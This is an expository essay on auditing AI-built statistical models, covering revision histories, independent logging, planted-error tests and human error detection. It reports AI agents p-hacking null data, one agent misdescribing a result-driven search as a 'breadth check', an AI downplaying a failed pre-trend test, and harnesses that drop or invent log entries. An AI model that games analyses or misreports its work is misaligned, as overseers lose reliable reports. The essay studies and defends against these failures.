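In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked three language models for priors on risk factors for heart disease and compared them with a public dataset from Cleveland. All three models got the direction of every effect right, such as the higher risk for men, but many of the priors were too narrow. All three also gave age a much stronger effect than it had in the data. Each model was asked for a more confident and a less confident set of priors, and all three favoured the more confident set, although for Claude and Gemini the less confident set agreed better with the data. These mismatches suggest that the models had not simply copied the Cleveland results, which would have been harder to rule out if the priors had matched the data closely.

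In *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025), Evans, Felland and colleagues used priors from chatbots to compare two radiation schedules for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, with data on only 28 patients. Each chatbot reviewed the literature and proposed a prior for the hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates at any given time. A radiation oncologist judged the priors sensible. The results hardly changed from one prior to another, so the researchers concluded that their findings were stable.

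The published numbers make that conclusion doubtful. With Grok's nearly flat prior, the estimated ratio was 2.76, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 10, or a standard deviation of about 0.60 on the logarithmic scale. Grok's informative prior had a standard deviation of 0.093 on the same scale, so it had about 40 times the weight of the data and should have largely determined the result. The last column gives the values from a normal approximation.

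| Informative prior | Prior median | Reported posterior median | Approximate median implied by prior and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 | 2.74 | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 1.10 | 2.68 | 1.2 |
| Grok | 1.07 | 2.71 | 1.1 |

The approximation is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The informative priors may never have entered the fitted model, in which case the sensitivity analysis compared one analysis with itself. Evans and colleagues argue that people should judge such priors, however they were produced, by comparing them with human experts' priors. That comparison would not have revealed this problem, so an auditor has to check both where a prior came from and whether the calculation used it.

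### What drug regulators ask for

Drug regulators already ask for this kind of trail. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration. It asks a sponsor, the company responsible for a trial, to document:

- the exact prior, its assumptions and the reasons for them
- every outside source behind an informative prior, and every source the sponsor excluded, with the reason
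- the steps taken to avoid selecting only favourable evidence
- the prior's influence, for example as an effective sample size
- the plan for handling prior-data conflict
- the planned analyses with other reasonable priors.

After the trial, the sponsor should also report the results under different degrees of borrowing and supply the code, software versions and random seeds.

The rule on excluded sources would be especially useful for AI-built models, because a record's citations can all be accurate even if unfavourable studies are missing. Distribird's list of dropped values partly meets this rule. A sponsor who relied on a language model's recall could not meet it, because nobody could list the studies behind the number or the ones left out.

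The FDA also wants the sponsor to discount borrowed evidence when its relevance is uncertain. If a trial in children gave adult results full weight, the adult data alone might meet the standard for success and outweigh the children's results. The Beta(18, 2) prior has a similar effect on the factories' record.

The sponsor should also fix the prior in the trial's protocol before the trial begins, so that no memory of the results can have shaped it. The grid company can't do this for its past 30 readings, but it can record a prior today and test it against next summer's peak.

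The guidance is not binding, and Penn still described it as a draft in October 2026. Europe is at an earlier stage, and the European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) mostly lists open questions. The agency plans to publish a draft reflection paper in September 2027 and a final one in June 2028. One listed topic is the repeated use of the same prior information. If two trials each borrow from the same earlier trial, a later analysis that pools their results counts the earlier patients twice, even if the priors in both trials are perfectly documented.

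## What should the revision history record, and does it help an auditor?

A model can pass its tests by luck even if an auditor finds nothing wrong with its program, recorded decisions or priors. Suppose the grid company's builder wrote 20 inadequate models, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing a check that should have rejected it. The chance that at least one passed is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The final program looks the same whether it was the first attempt or the twentieth, so the auditor needs the revision history to know how many models the builder tried.

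Real versions are not independent, because a builder usually revises one model and tests it on the same data. Similar versions tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the 64%. A builder that studies each failure and adjusts the next version to pass the check can raise that figure again.

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, estimate how much luck to expect when someone keeps the best-scoring model. Suppose K models predict new data equally well, and noise in the test gives their scores a standard deviation of σ. The best score will then exceed the average by about

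Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5)/K) × σ

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The excess is 0.67σ for two models, 1.73σ for 12, 1.96σ for 20 and 2.58σ for 100. An auditor who wants to correct for it needs the number of models and also the scores of the discarded ones, from which McLatchie and Vehtari estimate σ. The problem matters little if the builder compared two models or if one was far better than the rest. It can grow when the builder picks the best model in each round and revises that one, as many AI builders do.

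AI agents readily search for striking results. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. Four frontier agents reported a statistically significant effect in 54% to 98% of datasets. A test fixed in advance would produce one in about 5%.

The final report may show no sign of such a search. In the experiment with opposing beliefs about immigration, Miao and colleagues logged all 100 models that each agent tried, in ten rounds of ten. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened over the following rounds, and again when each agent chose one model to report. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this effect with the same language model but did not find it in two newer ones. When they asked one of the newer models,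 GPT-6-Luna, for a compelling finding, it still reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 datasets that had none.

### What a sufficient history contains

For each version of a model, an auditor needs:

- the complete program and its differences from the previous version
- the data and test results the builder had seen when it wrote that version
- the failed test or other reason that prompted the change
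- the results of every test on the new version
- whether the builder kept, replaced or abandoned it, and why
- who or what approved it, and what they had seen.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives similar advice for AI agents in general. It recommends that developers log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions, as well as inputs, tool calls and outputs.

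The table shows a short revision history for the power-line model. In this hypothetical example, the 30 peaks still average 104 MW with a standard deviation of 10 MW, but the last ten years average 11 MW more than the first ten. To test for growth, the builder simulates records from the fitted model and counts how often they contain a gap at least that large in either direction. All the figures are calculated with the unknowns fixed at their best-fitting values.

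| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Five-line program | Adds steady yearly growth to the mean | Replaces version 2's normal distribution with a Student-t |
| Data seen beforehand | Description only | All 30 readings | All 30 readings |
| Reason for the version | First attempt | Version 1 failed the growth check | Routine test of heavier tails |
| Growth check | Fails: only 1.4% of simulated records have such a gap | Passes | Passes |
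| Score on left-out readings | Lowest | Higher | Same as version 2 |
| Chance of a peak above 154 MW next year | 3 in 10 million | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 760 |
| Outcome | Replaced | Submitted | Abandoned: no gain in score |
| Approval | None | Planning engineer, who saw only version 2 | None |

Version 2 has growth of 0.55 MW a year, which puts next year's mean at 112.5 MW. The standard deviation around the trend is 8.8 MW. The final program contains this growth term and a normal distribution, but no record of the Student-t.

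An auditor learns from the history that the builder added the growth term after a check failed, and can ask an engineer whether demand really has been rising. Passing the check in version 2 is weak evidence, since the builder added the term in order to pass. The builder wrote the priors in version 1 before it saw the readings, but it added the growth prior afterward and could have based it on them. Three versions are too few for luck to have raised the score much.

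The abandoned version, version 3, matters most. It predicted the left-out readings as well as version 2 did, but put the chance of an overload far above the company's limit of 1 in 10,000. The builder dropped it because of a score that cannot determine the shape of the tail, and the engineer approved version 2 without knowing version 3 existed.

### Do logs make faults easier to find?

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this with two open-source systems that plan experiments, run them and write a paper: Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four kinds of fault:

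- **Poor benchmark choice:** testing a method on conveniently easy datasets.
- **Data leakage:** using test data during training.
- **Metric misuse:** reporting whichever measure makes the result look best.
- **Post-hoc selection:** trying several methods on the test data and reporting the winner.

Some of these faults arose naturally. Others, such as data leakage, were rare or absent, so the researchers planted them by changing the code and then the logs to match. They assembled 200 projects for each kind of fault, half of them faulty. The auditor received a description of the task, rules for spotting the fault, and either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

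| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts: benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Correct verdicts: data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Correct verdicts: metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Correct verdicts: post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Correct verdicts: all four | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

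The auditor did about as well as chance with only the paper. The logs and code helped a lot, but false alarms would still be a burden. If one project in ten were faulty, only about 22% of the flagged projects would have the fault.

The auditor in this study was a language model, a 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study therefore shows that such a model could find useful evidence in the logs and code. It doesn't show whether a person would find the same evidence, how long that would take, or whether people would raise fewer false alarms. The researchers also supplied the logs and code together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The altered logs truthfully recorded the planted faults, so the result may not apply to faults that the logs don't record.

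*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about people from a different task. It studied logs from AI agents that worked on 14 programming tasks for at most seven minutes each. Five people read one log per task, and their majority vote correctly named the fault the agent had worked on in 11 of the 14. So people can work out what happened from a short log, but they were much worse at noticing that a log was false. In a separate test, 20 people read original logs and copies with one careful alteration, with three people reading each log. The majority correctly identified 37% of the altered logs as altered, but also wrongly identified 10% of the originals as altered.

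### When the history is too long to read

Miao and colleagues collected more than 6,000 candidate models for the single question about immigration. That is too many to read in order, but an auditor can analyse the history as data. After removing models with major errors, the researchers sorted the remaining 4,392 by their estimates. About 71% were negative, and some results in each direction were statistically significant. The grid company's auditor could likewise sort every version by its chance of an overload and start with those that fail the limit, and would quickly find version 3.

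An auditor can also rerun the builder instead of relying on its log. Gunsilius and colleagues developed a way to do this for hypothesis tests, which report a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect:

1. They run the agent's chosen analysis on random subsamples of the data and separate those that give a p-value at least as small as the original from the rest.
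2. They restart the agent with the same instructions on subsamples from both groups.
3. They count how often it chooses the same analysis again.

If p is the original p-value, a₁ the share of repeat choices on the favourable subsamples and a₀ the share on the others, the corrected p-value is

p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

When the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the formula gives back p.

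In one test, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data on immigration and support for welfare. It tried six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest effect, but in its log it described the search as a "breadth check" that was not driven by results. When rerun, it chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, so its choice depended on the results. Correcting for this dependence raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. An auditor who accepted the description in the log would have missed the dependence.

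In simulations without any real effect, the correction reduced false findings from 98% to about 5%. It also made real effects harder to detect, finding one modest effect in about half of the datasets, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance. The method needs hundreds of runs and enough data to split, so it would not work with 30 yearly peaks. A Bayesian model would need a different version, since this one corrects only p-values.

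### Records the builder does not write

The system under audit usually writes its own history. The software that runs an agent, known as a harness, passes messages to the language model, carries out the model's commands and saves the log. Dai and colleagues used language models to inspect the source code of 16 harnesses and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

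These logs can be incomplete even if nobody intends to mislead. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one command at a time. If the language model sends more than one, the harness rejects the message and saves neither it nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs lacked commands that the model had sent. A model builder's history could lose an attempted version in the same way.

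A common safeguard is a content hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. If the history stores a hash of each program, dataset and result, an auditor can confirm that a score belongs to the version submitted. In a hash chain, each entry also includes the previous entry's hash, so if someone changes an early entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

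However, a hash chain doesn't show that the entries were true or complete when they were written. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out a message in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and its hash chain passed verification in all 28. Entries can also be deleted from the end, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain (*BioFirewall*, 2026). If the power-line builder controlled its own log, it could delete version 3 before submitting version 2, and the first two entries would still pass. To prevent this, an outside party has to hold the latest hash and the number of entries.

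A better remedy for missing or invented entries is a second record, written by the software environment in which the builder works. Dai and colleagues placed one recorder between the harness and the language model and another where the harness starts programs and changes files. They then compared this outside record with the log to find events the log had left out, and treated entries that appeared only in the log as suspect. The comparison exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

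For the power-line model, the environment could keep an outside record of every program the builder fits, every data file it opens and every score it receives. Checking the revision history against this record is mechanical, so nobody has to spot a missing entry by reading. The check would not show whether the builder's stated reasons were true, because a recorded message proves only that the language model sent it. The company could also tamper with a record it controls. In the test with fixed rules, the language model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and these matched the outside record exactly.

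Approvals also need an independent record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve any email with an attachment before its agent sends it outside the firm. The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation for one such email, but the firm's authorisation server had no approval for it, so the email broke the policy. In the power-line history, the company's own sign-off system should record the engineer's approval, with the hash of the exact version approved. Even then, the record wouldn't show how well the engineer understood the model.

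Zhao and colleagues also show that a claim of this kind is easier to disprove than to support. If the builder reports three versions and the environment recorded a fourth, the report is wrong. To support the report, the auditor needs evidence that the builder could not have fitted a model anywhere else. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But Zhao and colleagues note that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

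### Holding back data until the end

A full history lets an auditor estimate how much repeated testing has inflated a score. The company can avoid much of this inflation by keeping some data away from the builder until the model is final.

An instruction not to use test data to choose a model may not be enough. Luo and colleagues gave two AI systems sets of five experiments to choose from, then reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory chose it in 1% of trials before and 10% after. The part of each system that picked the best experiment could see the test scores, and they influenced its choice.

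For the power line, a person outside the project could withhold the last five readings until the builder submits a final program with its hash, and then run the test once. The environment's record would show whether the builder had opened the file of readings earlier. This keeps the builder from tuning the program to the test score, but someone still has to judge the tail on other grounds.

Publishing an analysis plan in advance is a weaker safeguard when the analyst is an AI system. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can run an available language model repeatedly and revise the analysis as soon as the results appear. Its title proposes registering the plan for a language model that doesn't exist yet, so that nobody can have tried the analysis on it.

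### Tracking changes to the model instead of its text

Programmers usually record versions with tools such as Git, which compare files line by line. These comparisons can mislead an auditor of probabilistic programs. Renaming `spread` to `sigma` changes several lines of the power-line program but leaves the model the same, while changing `spread` to `spread**2` adds only three characters but changes what the reported spread means.

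Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a 2026 plan by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for tools that would store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files. A comparison of versions 1 and 2 could then show that the mean now depends on the year and that nothing else has changed. The history would leave out cosmetic edits, so an auditor would have less to read.

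The plan also covers many AI agents working on one model in parallel. Each could start a branch, return to an earlier point or merge its work with another's, and the system would keep abandoned branches. When two branches conflicted, it would identify the rule that the combined model breaks. Suppose one agent converts the power-line readings to gigawatts while another adds a prior in megawatts. A text-based tool might merge the edits without a warning because they are on different lines of the file. A structured tool that tracked units could report the mismatch.

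ARIA expects its programme to run until the end of 2027, and the plan doesn't include a test of whether structured histories help people find faults. A structured history would still need an independent record of what the builder ran, because the builder could omit a branch from it as easily as from a text log.

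## How well do people find errors in models they can fully inspect?

An auditor who has the program, the recorded decisions, the sources of the priors and an independent history still has to notice the errors. Researchers have studied how well people do this with price formulas, data analyses and marked schoolwork. In most of these experiments, people missed many of the errors.

### When people can see the formula

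*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Some had a formula with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the formula's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same, so the researchers could attribute differences between these groups to the presentation.

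In the first experiment, people who could see the two-input formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people given the hidden eight-input formula, although all of them would have done better on average by accepting the predictions.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula overpriced it by adding the full amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with all prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

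Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who saw the coefficients did worse because the numbers distracted them from the apartment itself, and the other two experiments suggest the same. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimate for every apartment before they saw the formula, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them do worse. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a message that pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the coefficients again did worse without the message, but the difference essentially disappeared when the message was shown.

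Before opening the program, an auditor can copy the third experiment by writing down what a model of yearly peak loads should contain. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) found that analysts reviewing an AI system's work often make a similar quick check, comparing the output with the result they expected.

The participants were laypeople who wanted a good price estimate, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the formula. The researchers, who were looking for faults, saw from the coefficients that each bathroom added so much value that the formula would overprice an apartment with too many, and they designed their test cases accordingly. Being able to read a model may therefore help someone looking for its faults more than someone using it.

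### When people read an explanation

Many people who depend on an AI-built model will read only a description of it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a television company's sales. The language model Llama 3.1 70B had written the code and the explanations, but the participants saw only the explanations. The researchers had checked the explanations against the code and corrected any errors, so they were more reliable than an AI builder's own description would be.

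Virk and Liu also tried to make participants careful. Every task came with a warning that the AI's work often contains mistakes, and participants had to restate the method in their own words. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay.

Even so, the group did not consistently find any of the flaws, and all ten people missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Spotting many of the missed flaws required no technical knowledge. For example, one analysis looked for the best levels of advertising and other sales drivers only within the ranges the company had already tried, and nobody objected.

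Participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored the time of year, and nobody named the inputs missing from another analysis. The constant mean in the power-line program is the same kind of omission.

A second survey, with 18 people, tested two changes to the explanations. The researchers divided every explanation into numbered steps, and in half the cases they also listed two alternatives for each step. One analysis was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tested only $1,000. In the first survey, five of ten people noticed this error. In the second, eight of nine noticed it with numbered steps alone, but only four of nine did when the alternatives were also listed.

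On some other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, though often not the flaws the alternatives pointed to. The groups are too small to show whether alternatives help. Some participants found the alternatives too technical, so a decision record that lists them may need a version that non-specialists can judge.

### When experts have the code and the data

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a real audit. The organisers assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published article with the data and code needed to rerun the study. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results, find errors and propose further checks. The organisers had already found coding errors in some of the studies and kept them secret. These included wrongly defined variables,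 incorrectly merged datasets, and code that did not match the article.

The human-only teams could not use AI. The AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. The AI-led teams had to pass everything to ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article, code or data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
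| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Known errors missed (approximate) | 78% | 82% | 93% |

A major error is one that could affect the claims being tested. The figures in the last row are calculated from the overall average, 84.6%, and the estimated differences between the three kinds of team, adjusted for factors such as the team members' experience.

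Nearly all the human-only teams reproduced the published numbers, yet they missed almost four-fifths of the errors the organisers knew about. Running code successfully is therefore weak evidence that the code is right. The teams might have done better with more time or a stronger incentive, since every participant became a co-author of the paper regardless of performance. But the true share of missed errors could be higher, because the organisers may not have found every error.

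The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams, a statistically significant difference. The differences in minor errors were not significant. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people without AI may have tried harder, while those with it may have shifted some responsibility to ChatGPT.

The experiment ran from February to November 2024, and the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the results for the AI-led teams are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The drop in major errors found by the AI-assisted teams may be out of date too, but if people were relying on the AI instead of looking for themselves, a better model might not change that.

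### When people know that the answer came from AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how much such a label matters. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a proposed score of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could easily work out the fair score, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers also varied whether they attributed the proposed score to a colleague or to an AI system.

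When the proposed score was too low, the teachers' own scores were on average 1.4 points from the fair score if they believed the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they believed it came from an AI system. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed score was too high, the average gap was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 points with the AI label, and the label had no significant effect.

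The label had a smaller effect than the proposal itself. A teacher who accepted the 5 would have been three points off. The average teacher removed only about a third to a half of that error, even though the right answer was clear from the list. Goulas and colleagues point out that real grading is more ambiguous, and that ambiguity and time pressure could make people rely on the AI more or judge more independently.

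The grid company could reduce both influences by letting its auditor reach a verdict before seeing the builder's conclusion. It could also mix human-written programs with AI-written ones and remove the writers' names.

### When people must approve each stage

People can also decide at fixed points whether an AI system's work may continue. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of organising AI research on four health and population datasets. In the unrestricted version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out every stage without human approval. In the restricted version, the language model proposed questions, criticised methods and wrote the text, while fixed code prepared the data and calculated the results. A person had to approve the research question and the method for establishing cause and effect before seeing the results, and later had to approve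 the final publication.

Out of 100 studies in each version, 72 of the unrestricted ones had a critical failure, compared with 16 of the restricted ones. This comparison can't show how much the human decisions contributed, because the restricted version also took calculation away from the language model. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two changes with 80 further runs, 20 for each combination:

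| Failed runs out of 20 | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 | 7 |
| Code written by the language model | 9 | 14 |

With the human decisions added, the first row had three fewer failures and the second had five fewer. Adding them appears to help in both cases, but differences of this size could be due to chance.

The researchers also counted a run as a success if a person found a serious flaw and refused to approve the study, because the unreliable claim went no further. Expert reviewers judged the method not credible in 35 of the 100 restricted studies, but only 16 studies counted as failures. At least 19 studies with a doubtful method were therefore not counted, presumably because a person had stopped them. If they had been, there would have been at least 35 failures among the restricted studies, and the number of failures would have fallen by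 about half at most, instead of by more than three-quarters.

Stopping bad work is still valuable. One study tried to measure how a Chinese health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. A standard test showed that inflammation was already following different trends in the two groups before the scheme began. The AI played this down in early drafts, and a person eventually refused to approve the study.

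But someone who refused every study would have had no failures under this count. To judge the decision-makers, the researchers would also need to know how often sound studies were refused. The researchers did not measure how long each decision took, what the decision-makers looked at or whether others would have agreed with them.

The grid company could still make its decisions in the same order. If its engineer has to approve the distribution before anyone calculates the chance of an overload, a convenient answer can't influence that choice.

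### Do these results apply to generative models?

The participants in these experiments did not audit generative models. The apartment buyers' task was easier than such an audit in one respect, because most people have some idea of what a one-bedroom apartment is worth. Few have a similar sense of whether the yearly chance of an overload should be 3 in 10 million or 1 in 1,000. A model with the wrong tail also produces ordinary-looking peaks in nearly every simulated year, so an auditor would see nothing as odd as a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms might seem.

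An auditor of a probabilistic program also has some advantages over the participants in the apartment and marketing experiments. The participants could only look at what the researchers showed them, while the auditor can run the program without data, change a distribution and refit the model. A specialist auditor would know more than the participants did.

Brodeur and colleagues' results probably apply best to the code that prepares data for a model. An AI builder can define a variable wrongly or merge two files badly before it writes any probability distribution, and the expert teams often missed errors of these kinds. No comparable measurement exists for a badly chosen likelihood or prior. The choice of likelihood or prior is at least easy to find in a five-line program, while the teams had to work through whole collections of scripts.

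Omissions are probably hard to notice in any kind of audit. But the detection rate in one kind of audit is a poor predictor of the rate in another, so an organisation that relies on audits has to measure its own detection rate.

### Planting known errors

One way to measure an audit is to hide known errors in a copy of the model and count how many the auditor finds. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) describes a version of this method that an accredited laboratory has used to test software.

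Suppose the grid company plants ten errors, and the auditor finds six of them along with nine genuine ones. If the planted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones, the auditor has found about 60% of the genuine errors too. In that case, the model had about 9/0.6 = 15 genuine errors, and the auditor missed about six of them.

With only ten planted errors, this estimate is very uncertain. Finding six of the ten is consistent with a true detection rate between about 26% and 88%, so the total could be from 10 to 34. To show with 95% confidence that a detection rate is above 90%, an auditor would have to find every one of at least 29 planted errors.

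The method fails if the planted errors are unrealistic. An auditor who catches many easily planted errors, such as `spread**2` in place of `spread`, may still overlook a missing variable. The company should plant omissions as well, for example by removing a growth term that the data support, deleting a decision from the written account, or leaving an abandoned version out of the revision history. It could also reuse real errors from past models, much as Brodeur and colleagues used errors already in published studies.

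The auditor should not know which audits contain planted errors, since people may look harder during a test. Some copies should contain no planted errors, so that the company can also measure how often the auditor raises false alarms. Afterwards, someone has to make sure no planted error reaches the working model.

The company could use the same method to learn which records are worth keeping. It could plant the same errors in every copy of the program, then give some auditors only the program and others the program with its decision record or revision history. If the auditors with the extra record found no more errors in the same time, that record would not be helping them in its current form.

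### Estimating missed errors from overlap

A company can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting errors, if two auditors examine the same model separately. Suppose the first auditor finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including 6 of the first auditor's 12. This suggests that the second auditor finds about half of all errors, so the model has about 20. Together the auditors found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so they both missed about 4.

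The mathematician George Pólya suggested this estimate for proofreaders in 1975. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out the reasoning. If a text contains e errors and the two readers find each error with probabilities p and q, they find about a = pe and b = qe errors. If they work independently, they have about c = pqe in common. Therefore

ab/c ≈ (pe × qe)/(pqe) = e

and neither p nor q has to be known in advance.

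Klazar also proves a limit on how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, but it is useful only for very large numbers of errors. With detection rates of 60% and 50%, the theorem guarantees a 95% probability that the estimate is within 50% of the true total only if there are about 4,100 errors or more. The method usually does better than this, but estimates from small counts remain unreliable. With one fewer error in common, the estimated total in the example would rise from 20 to 24, and the number still unfound from four to seven. With one more in common, the total would fall to about 17 and the number unfound to two.

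The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- **The auditors work independently.** *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) defines this as meaning that one searcher's discovery of an item does not affect the other's chance of finding it. If the auditors compare notes, they will have more errors in common and the estimate will be too low. If one concentrates on the code and the other on the priors, they will have few in common and it will be too high. With only two shared errors, the same lists would imply a total of 60.
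- **The errors are equally easy to find.** Suppose there are 20 errors, and each auditor has a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. Each auditor finds about ten errors, and about 8.2 are the same. The estimated total is then 10 × 10/8.2, or about 12, so the audit appears almost complete when about eight errors remain.
- **Every reported error is real.** If three of the first auditor's 12 errors and two of the second's ten were false alarms, and none of these were on both lists, the correct estimate would be 9 × 8/6 = 12 instead of 20. Only one error would remain unfound.

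The second assumption is the least plausible for probabilistic models. If both auditors learned statistics from the same textbooks, they may notice the same coding errors and overlook the same missing variable. An error that neither could have found appears on neither list, so it doesn't affect the estimate.

Software inspection researchers have developed versions of the method for errors of unequal difficulty and reviewers of unequal skill. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts these versions into four types by which of the two differences they allow for. Two lists aren't enough to estimate how much the difficulty varies, so a company would need more auditors to use the versions that allow for it. It should choose auditors with different backgrounds, such as a statistician and a grid engineer, but the estimate would still leave out any error that none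 of them could find.

Planted errors can expose this problem, because the company knows how many there are. Suppose it plants ten errors. The first auditor finds six of them, and the second finds five of those same six. The overlap formula gives an estimate of 6 × 5/5 = 6 planted errors instead of ten. The company would then know that its auditors tend to miss the same errors, and that their estimate of the genuine errors is probably too low as well.

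## What does guaranteed-safe AI ask of the people who audit its world models?

Suppose the grid company plans to let an AI controller decide every hour how much power to send down the line. The company first wants a proof that the yearly chance of a load above 154 MW stays below 1 in 10,000. In guaranteed-safe AI, the verifier checks every step of such a proof but assumes the world model is accurate.

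The verifier could prove that the controller meets the limit if the model uses the normal distribution, and that it does not if the model uses the Student-t. Both proofs would be valid, so neither would reveal a mistake about the tail. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, Yu (2026) warns that such errors can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself.

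The trust base of a guarantee is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof checker does not check. For the power line, this includes the world model, the specification, the meters and the assumption that the installed controller is the one in the proof. It also includes the checker's own code, although that code can be small enough for people to verify separately.

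Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect of the AI system that matters to the specification. An auditor therefore has to look for missing effects as well as wrong ones, and people are probably bad at noticing omissions. Auditors need to check the specification just as carefully. If it relies on a measure that only usually tracks harm, a controller that optimises strongly may find actions that score well on the measure but still cause harm.

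### How often may the model be wrong?

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on the damage from model errors. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it has been right at every step so far, it is right at the next with probability at least 1 − ε, so the probabilities multiply. The product is a lower bound on the probability of avoiding an accident, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to one.

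At one step an hour, 1,000 steps take about six weeks. The table gives the bound for that period and the test that would justify each ε from experience alone. The test must run without a model error long enough to give 95% confidence that the error rate is at most ε.

| ε | Bound for 1,000 steps | Error-free steps needed | Time at one step an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 3,000 | 4 months |
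| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 3 million | 340 years |
| 0.0000001 | 0.9999 | 30 million | 3,400 years |

The company could test for the first ε, but a 37% guarantee is useless. Even over six weeks, a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires the ε in the last row. An auditor can justify an ε that small only on grounds other than testing, such as a physical law or a device that enforces a limit. Testing is also harder than it looks from the table. The normal and Student-t models both predict ordinary hours nearly all the time, so an ordinary hour doesn't show that the model was right.

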